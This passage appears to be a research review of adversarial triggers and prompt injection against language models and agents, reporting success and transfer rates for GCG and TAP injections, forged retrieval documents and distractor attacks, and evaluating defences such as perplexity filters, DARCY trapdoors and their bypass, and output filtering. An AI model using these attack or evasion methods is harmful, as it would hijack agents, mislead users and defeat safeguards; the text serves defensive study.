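| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, universal injections worked almost as well as those tailored to one case. Hofer and colleagues suggest this is because an agent's input already lists its tools and explains how to call them, so the injection can point the model to this information instead of supplying it. On GPT-5, a much stronger commercial model, single attempts with the universal prose injections succeeded only 4.7% of the time. But at least one of four attempts succeeded on 30% of the test cases, about twice the figure for tailored injections, so an attacker who can try repeatedly is more dangerous than the single-attempt rate suggests. On travel tasks, which Hofer and colleagues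 kept out of the search, the universal injections never worked on GPT-5 but remained effective on Qwen3-4B.

On Qwen3-4B, a plain written command in the same place, which needs no search, succeeded about 25% of the time in the team-chat tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, but almost never in the other two settings. The differences between settings were larger for the searched attacks. Prose injections written for one case succeeded about 67% of the time in the team-chat tasks, while the e-mail and calendar tasks remained the hardest to attack.

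Hofer and colleagues then tested GCG injections built on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 test cases and only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so the success rates for Qwen3-4B are higher here than in the main experiment.

| Model | Injection for one case | Universal injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
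| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The injections kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model nearly sixty times as large, but lost almost all of it outside the family. Universal injections transferred better than those tailored to a single case. On Qwen3-32B, the universal ones kept about three quarters of their success and the tailored ones about two fifths. A string that has to work in many contexts probably can't depend as much on the peculiarities of any one, and some of that robustness may carry over to a related model. With only 20 test cases, this pattern is tentative.

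The transfer within the Qwen family contrasts with the failures to transfer between the two Llama 2 chatbots. One possible reason is that the attacks had different goals. The triggers in the Llama 2 experiments had to overcome safety training, which teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Sending an e-mail is an ordinary act for an agent, so the injection only has to make the agent follow an instruction from the wrong person, and training against harmful content does little to prevent this.

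Results from GCG may also understate how well triggers can transfer. In a side experiment on Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient ranking with random token choices, and the success rate was no worse (about 33%, against 25% with gradients). If the gradients gave so little guidance, a better search might find strings that work more often and transfer to more models. The figures for commercial models also cover only the frontier models of 2025, which now have successors.

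### Documents forged for one question

Many question-answering systems use retrieval, in which a search component picks a few documents from a large collection and places them in the language model's prompt. Several recent studies attack such systems to produce a chosen wrong answer, and they report high success rates on recent models. But the attacker in these studies knows the question in advance and writes documents for it. The attacks therefore resemble Jia and Liang's distracting sentences more than the universal trigger, which has to work on questions the attacker has never seen.

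In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) forged ten documents for each question, mixing false statements that supported the chosen answer with harmless text on the subject. They tested the documents on three public question sets against seven defences, one at a time. The language model GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each reply gave the chosen answer. The table shows the average over the seven defences.

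| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.9% | 35.4% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8% | 31.6% | 24.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62.6% | 32.4% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.80% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.09% | not tested | not tested |

The rates hardly vary by model, but they differ by more than 35 points between the question sets HotpotQA and MS MARCO for every model tested on both. The main obstacle therefore seems to be getting the documents into the prompt, rather than influencing the model's answer once they are there. Jung and colleagues didn't need any access to the attacked models to build the documents.

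The judge's decisions are fairly trustworthy. On 100 HotpotQA questions, they agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time on average. An average over the seven defences doesn't give the rate on an unprotected system, but one of the defences removes only documents that repeat the question, which the attack documents avoid doing. The rates under that defence, 75.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 72.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, are probably close to those for an undefended system.

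A model that repeats an answer planted in forged documents makes a different mistake from BiDAF. The "why" trigger gave no evidence that Tesla walked in order to kill anyone, and a person would see that at once. Forged documents do contain evidence, though it is false, and in the *CamoDocs* tests they could make up half or more of what the model received. A careful person with only those documents to go on might be misled too. High success rates with forged documents show how much a system relies on its sources, but they are weak evidence about whether strange tokens can still steer it.

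Comparing such figures across papers is risky because their criteria differ so much. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) forged one document per question and tested four older models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models endorsed the planted answer on 48.6% to 57.5% of questions, as judged by GPT-4. On Natural Questions, the forged document reached the top ten search results for 84.6% of questions, so some attacks failed during retrieval, before the model read anything.

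Qian also re-ran an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, which had a reported success rate of 97%. The original test used five forged documents per question and counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. Qian used one document and a judge who required the reply to endorse the answer, and the rate was 48.2%. The two tests also used different document collections and target answers, so the stricter judging explains only part of the drop.

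### The original triggers on current models

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of the original SQuAD or GPT-2 triggers on current models. The reading-comprehension triggers would be simple to test, since they are ordinary text that fits in front of any paragraph. But a current model would write its answer instead of selecting it from the paragraph, so researchers would have to decide what counts as a match.

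Two recent papers come close to addressing this question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues re-ran the 2019 search with code based on the original, but they give figures only for film reviews and SNLI. One three-word trigger cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. This was a larger fall than in 2019, but the trigger consisted of openly negative words, which Wallace and colleagues had excluded from theirs. The result confirms that the search works on classifiers, but leaves the harder tasks of reading comprehension and text generation untested.

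Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the 2019 method with their own attack in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*. They put a fixed prefix before every question in nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, and gave the tests to four open chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Scores rose by 0.4 points on average. The largest fall was 4.5 points, on school mathematics problems, and the largest rise was 5.3, on questions that invite common misconceptions. The prefix did almost no general harm, but the experiment measured only whether the chatbots answered correctly. It doesn't settle whether the 2019 method can force a particular answer from these models, because a trigger can do that in some cases while leaving most correct answers unchanged.

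The same four chatbots were vulnerable to fixed text. For each one, Wu and colleagues searched for a short phrase that disturbed the way it would normally begin a reply. They then added the same phrase to every test question, none of which had been used in the search. Scores fell by an average of 40.2 points when the phrase came after the question and, in a separate search for phrases to put before the question, by 25.1 points.

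This attack was untargeted, meaning Wu and colleagues didn't decide in advance how the chatbots should fail. Each chatbot still failed in its own consistent way. In a sample of 250 damaged answers from each, 88% of Qwen's were very short, 97% of Mistral's were long and off topic, and 61% of Llama's were well-formed but wrong.

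## What protects a model against trigger prefixes?

A defence can act on a model's input, the way it generates output, its training, or the output itself. How well the defence works depends on what the attacker knows. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes a non-adaptive attacker, who doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed attack, from an adaptive one, who knows the defence's prompts and decision rules and refines the attack to get past them. Several of the defences below have been tested only against non-adaptive attackers.

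### Matching every part of the question

BiDAF often chose a planted answer because it suited the question word, even though the rest of the question had no match in the trigger. Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, built a reader that has to match the other parts of the question too. It works in four steps:

1. A parser splits the question and the paragraph into predicates (mostly verbs) and their arguments (who did what, to whom and when). These become the nodes of two graphs, with an edge between each predicate and its arguments. Other edges join phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "Super Bowl 50" and "the game".
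2. BERT processes the question and paragraph together and produces a list of numbers for each node. The dot product of two lists is the score for matching a question node with a paragraph node.
3. A beam search looks for the set of matches with the highest total score. Neighbouring nodes in the question must match nodes that are at most three steps apart in the paragraph.
4. The paragraph node matched with the question word should contain the answer. An ordinary BERT reader then extracts the answer from the sentence around that node.

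Suppose the question is "What day was Super Bowl 50 played?" In the right sentence, the matches for "what day", "played" and "Super Bowl 50" might score 7, 8 and 9, for a total of 24. A planted "january 2014" might score 9 as a match for "what day", but if the other words in the trigger score only 2 and 1 for the other two phrases, the total is 12 and the model doesn't choose the planted answer.

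Chen and Durrett tested this reader and an ordinary BERT reader with the SQuAD triggers that Wallace and colleagues published. The table gives each reader's F1 score against the correct answers, without and with a trigger.

| Question type | BERT reader | Alignment reader |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 76.5 → 59.7 (−16.8) | 75.1 → 71.3 (−3.8) |
| When | 90.3 → 80.9 (−9.4) | 88.4 → 82.8 (−5.6) |
| Who | 87.1 → 78.5 (−8.6) | 84.7 → 82.7 (−2.0) |
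| Where | 84.1 → 75.8 (−8.3) | 83.6 → 81.4 (−2.2) |

The alignment reader's score fell less than BERT's on every type of question and ended higher each time. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions, where its F1 was 84.5 and BERT's was 87.8.

These figures set only a rough ceiling on how often either reader returned the planted answer. A planted answer usually shares no words with the right one and scores zero, so the share of planted answers can't be much above 100 minus the F1. For the BERT reader, the ceiling is about 19% to 24% on "who", "when" and "where" questions and 40% on "why" questions. On BiDAF, the one-model triggers succeeded on 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. Many triggers that worked on BiDAF therefore seem to have failed on BERT, even without a special defence.

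Chen and Durrett didn't search for new triggers against their own reader. Such a search would be difficult because one fixed trigger can't contain the names and verbs of every question. But BERT computes the match scores from the whole text, including the trigger, so a search might still find words that distort those scores.

The match scores also let the reader decline to answer. On Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, Chen and Durrett tried a rule that a name in the question could match only the same name in the paragraph. F1 rose by 8.6 points to 71.4, but the reader answered only 60% of the questions. A more flexible rule, which rejected an answer if any one match scored far below the best, did better when answering the same share of questions. The BERT reader's own confidence was little help, since even its most confident answers were often wrong. Chen and Durrett report no results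 for these rules on universal triggers. The name rule should block many planted answers, because a trigger contains no match for a name in the question such as "Tesla". However, a parser might join the trigger to the paragraph's first sentence and so create a link.

### Steering a generator as it writes

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left GPT-2's parameters alone and changed its internal numbers during generation. GPT-2 stores numbers for every earlier token and uses them to compute the next one. Their method attaches a small classifier, trained on online comments labelled for toxicity, and uses its gradient to adjust the stored numbers. With the settings for detoxification, each update is

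$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert}$$

Here $H$ is the stored numbers, $\Delta H$ is the change to them (initially zero), $a$ is the desired quality (non-toxic text), and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method makes ten such updates before it samples each token. It can change the numbers by any small amount, whereas a trigger search is restricted to whole tokens.

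Without limits, the updates would soon produce nonsense that satisfies the classifier. The method therefore penalizes changes that move the next-token probabilities far from GPT-2's. It also blends the two sets of probabilities by raising the steered probability to the power 0.9 and the original to the power 0.1, multiplying them, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, if there were only two possible words and steering cut the probability of the hostile one from 0.8 to 0.1, the blend would give it 0.14.

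Dathathri and colleagues tested ten triggers, using code that Wallace and colleagues had released, and generated 50 samples for each. Four volunteers labelled the samples as toxic or not. Steering reduced the number of toxic samples from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 (4.6%). For the strongest trigger, the one published in 2019, the count fell from 41 of 50 to 2. For two others, it fell from 31 and 33 to 2 each.

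Fifty samples are too few to estimate the rate for any one trigger precisely. With 2 toxic samples in 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. But the overall fall in toxic samples is far too large to be chance. On ordinary prompts, which consisted only of the name of a racial or religious group, the number of toxic samples fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, and the change wasn't statistically significant for any of the three groups.

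The triggers in this test were found by searching against GPT-2 without steering. An attacker who included the steering in the search might find triggers that lead to hostile text the classifier misses. Dathathri and colleagues also don't report how fluent the detoxified text was. When they steered GPT-2 towards positive or negative sentiment, also with a single sample, human judges' average fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

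Mehrabi and colleagues' defence for the chatbot DialoGPT first runs a toxicity classifier on the chatbot's reply. If the reply is toxic, one program finds the words that made the classifier label it toxic, and another finds the words in the attacker's message that did most to produce them. The defence masks those words and generates a new reply, repeating the process if necessary. Masking one word was nearly always enough, and the classifier rated none of the final replies toxic.

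That perfect score is partly circular, because the defence keeps masking words until the same classifier rates the output as non-toxic. In a separate test on GPT-2 with 100,000 prompts known to produce toxic text, one round of masking cut the number of toxic outputs by 81% as measured by the defence's own classifier, but by only 31% and 23% as measured by two others. Mehrabi and colleagues also note that masking may fail when no single word makes a sentence toxic.

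### Filtering improbable text

Most triggers look like nonsense, so a system could reject them before they reach the model. A common test is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\Big)$$

A text's perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 0.0001. The filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

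Mehrabi and colleagues found that triggers from the 2019 search had an average perplexity of about 10 million under GPT-2, compared with about 39 for ordinary DialoGPT conversations.

A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole text can miss a short trigger in a long paragraph. If ten trigger tokens with a perplexity of 10,000 come before 120 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 30, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 47, which many harmless texts would exceed. A windowed filter avoids this by measuring a few tokens at a time, so a ten-token window over the trigger would still measure 10,000.

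The window also helps against an attacker who knows about the filter. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) added a perplexity penalty to the GCG search. At the highest penalty weight that left the attack effective, almost all the resulting strings passed a plain filter, but only 20% passed a windowed one.

The perplexity threshold is harder to set in practice. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on two Gemini 1.5 models and found that it worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but badly against one that writes readable text. The filter may also block harmless inputs, because code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined BEAST, an attack that draws its tokens from a model's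 own predictions. BEAST raised the highest perplexity in any ten-token window for only 2 of 21 inputs, and ordinary inputs varied so much that no threshold would have separated them well from attacked ones.

### Triggers that read like English

An attacker can also search only among natural-sounding phrases. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search follows the gradient of the classifier's loss to change the numbers rather than the words. It stays within a fixed distance of the starting point because phrases become less natural further away. The researchers ran 256 searches and chose the final trigger by a score that combined the classifier's accuracy with the phrase's loss under GPT-2.

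The table compares their eight-word triggers with triggers of the same length from the 2019 method. It gives the classifier's accuracy, which the attacker wants to lower.

| Inputs | No trigger | 2019 method | Natural trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 89.0% | 15.5% | 27.0% |
| Negative film reviews | 82.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
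| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8% | 23.0% | 26.8% |

The natural triggers were slightly weaker but harder to spot. One of them, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", is odd but made of common words. By contrast, the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" appear an average of 14 times each in the training reviews, compared with 6,700 times for a typical word. People judged 44% of the natural triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the 2019 method and 83% for real text. On SNLI, the natural triggers had a lower loss under GPT-2 than the sentences they were added to, so a perplexity filter strict enough to block them would also block much of the ordinary text.

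Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the 2019 search but allowed only certain patterns of words, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun, and added a penalty for high perplexity. Their triggers cut a classifier's accuracy from 91% to 4% on positive reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative ones. But one of the triggers for positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". That phrase may pass a grammar check, but a person would also take it as a sign of a bad review, so the result is weak evidence that natural triggers can change a classifier's output without anyone noticing.

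*LinkPrompt* (2024) tested natural triggers against a filter that deletes words if the text becomes more probable without them. With one exception, the filter weakened these triggers less than it weakened triggers from an earlier method.

All three of these studies attacked classifiers, and none tried to build a natural trigger containing a planted answer that a SQuAD model would choose, which would probably be harder. The "why" trigger for BiDAF lost nearly all its effect when Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around the answer, so a search restricted to grammatical orders might find few effective triggers. Jia and Liang's grammatical sentences did mislead BiDAF, but each used words from the question it targeted.

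Mehrabi and colleagues provide some evidence for text generators. When they rewarded triggers for being probable text, the average perplexity fell to about 10,000, which a filter could still catch. Another method lowered it to about 160. This method finds one-word triggers, has DialoGPT write a full message from each one and the conversation so far, and sends the most toxic message. Human raters found that these messages drew toxic replies about as often as the original triggers did. But the message changes with every conversation, so the most natural of these attacks is no longer a universal trigger.

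### Baiting the search

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, designed a defence specifically for universal triggers. During training, they plant "trapdoor" words that push a classifier strongly towards a label. An attacker who later searches for triggers tends to find tokens with similar effects, and a separate detector recognizes the pattern these tokens produce inside the network. The detector caught up to 99% of attacks and in most cases flagged fewer than 2% of clean texts.

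*Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) then adapted the search to keep only candidate triggers for which the detector's output stayed close to its output on ordinary texts. On film reviews with one type of classifier, the detector caught 99.5% of triggers from the 2019 method but only 1.7% of the new ones. The new triggers cut the classifier's accuracy from 75.5% to 0.7%. Adding more trapdoors was impractical because 50 of them lowered this classifier's accuracy by about 35%.

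Peng and colleagues say that their triggers also work on reading comprehension and text generation, but they give little evidence. Their "why" trigger for SQuAD differs only in punctuation from the one Wallace and colleagues published in 2019, and it has the same score on BiDAF, 31.6%. Their printed GPT-2 example uses the trigger from that 2019 paper. They don't describe a detector in either test, so the results don't show whether a trigger for a chosen answer or text could get past one.

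### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data so that the model learns to ignore them. Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for triggers against a film-review classifier, added them to the start of training reviews, retrained the classifier and repeated this 100 times. Its accuracy on negative reviews with a trigger rose from 3% to 49%, while its accuracy without a trigger went from 82% to 84%. The paper's abstract lists the starting accuracy as 12%, but that figure comes from a separate experiment with natural triggers.

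The retrained classifier still got half of the attacked reviews wrong, which is no better than guessing between two labels. Arockiaraj and colleagues tested only attacks that make negative reviews look positive, with triggers that were mostly words of praise. The best result came from training only on reviews that began with a trigger. The classifier may therefore have learned to give less weight to the first few words, and an attacker could get around this by putting the trigger at the end. Testing the trigger in another position would settle this. Peng and colleagues found that three other forms of adversarial training also gave BERT classifiers little protection, with the new triggers lowering their accuracy by 34 to 68 percentage points.

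*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of attack on newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attack inserted an unrelated task into the prompt, such as a competition math problem or a logic puzzle, with an instruction to work on it. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a set of knowledge questions fell from 89.2% to below 1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 99.0% to between 85% and 90%.

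To train models to resist distractors, Zhang and colleagues collected about 5,100 good responses to prompts with distractors, and 1,500 pairs of a good and a bad response. They trained four small models first to imitate the good responses, then to prefer the good response in each pair. The table gives accuracy with a distractor present, before and after training.

| Model | Knowledge questions | Mathematics | Judging two responses |
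|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 4.5% → 57.8% | 28.3% → 76.0% | 5.8% → 57.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 13.7% → 60.6% | 42.8% → 89.1% | 3.1% → 32.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 7.2% → 55.1% | 37.5% → 79.3% | 2.4% → 15.2% |
| Deepseek-Llama-8B | 30.2% → 39.0% | 77.9% → 81.7% | 5.2% → 3.2% |

The gains were large for three models and small for Deepseek-Llama-8B, which got worse at judging responses. Even after training, Qwen-3-8B still scored well below the 84.0% it had reached on the knowledge questions without a distractor. Nearly all the improvement came from imitation. Training on the preference pairs alone changed little, although in tests by Meade and colleagues, chatbots trained with preference optimisation had resisted GCG triggers better than others.

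The training and test prompts contained the same types of distractor, so the results don't show how well the protection extends to new types. The distractors were also readable tasks with explicit instructions, and nobody had optimised their wording against the models, so a model that has learned to ignore them may still be vulnerable to a string of tokens chosen using gradients.

### Attackers who know the defence

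*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules) and prompt injection. Adaptive attacks got past all of them, and the researchers checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't merely exploited the scoring. The 12 defences came with different benchmarks, so the results don't rank them.

Adaptive attacks don't always defeat a defence. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) retrained image classifiers to resist universal, targeted image patterns, which had succeeded 81.3% of the time on average. Two adaptive attacks on the retrained models succeeded 16.5% and 1.1% of the time. But this defence is for image classifiers, and a text generator has far more possible outputs to protect.

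Checking a model's output has held up better than asking the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacking language model, which revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to make another model reveal secrets from its instructions. Every set-up that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user received it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The test favoured the filter because developers could specify in advance which secrets it should look for.

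Offensive text has no fixed form, so filtering it requires a classifier, which can make mistakes. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) compared input and output filters against suffixes that make chatbots answer harmful requests. Its fluent suffixes had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for those from GCG, another attack, and perplexity filters missed them. When Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, checked the responses instead, the success rates of three attacks fell from 54–77% to 6–18%. The attackers hadn't tailored these suffixes to evade the classifier.

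An output filter of this kind could catch much of what the GPT-2 trigger produces, but it offers little protection against a planted answer. The phrase "January 2014" is harmless, and is wrong only because the paragraph doesn't support it as an answer to that question. A system can catch this only by comparing the answer with both the question and the paragraph, as Chen and Durrett's reader does.
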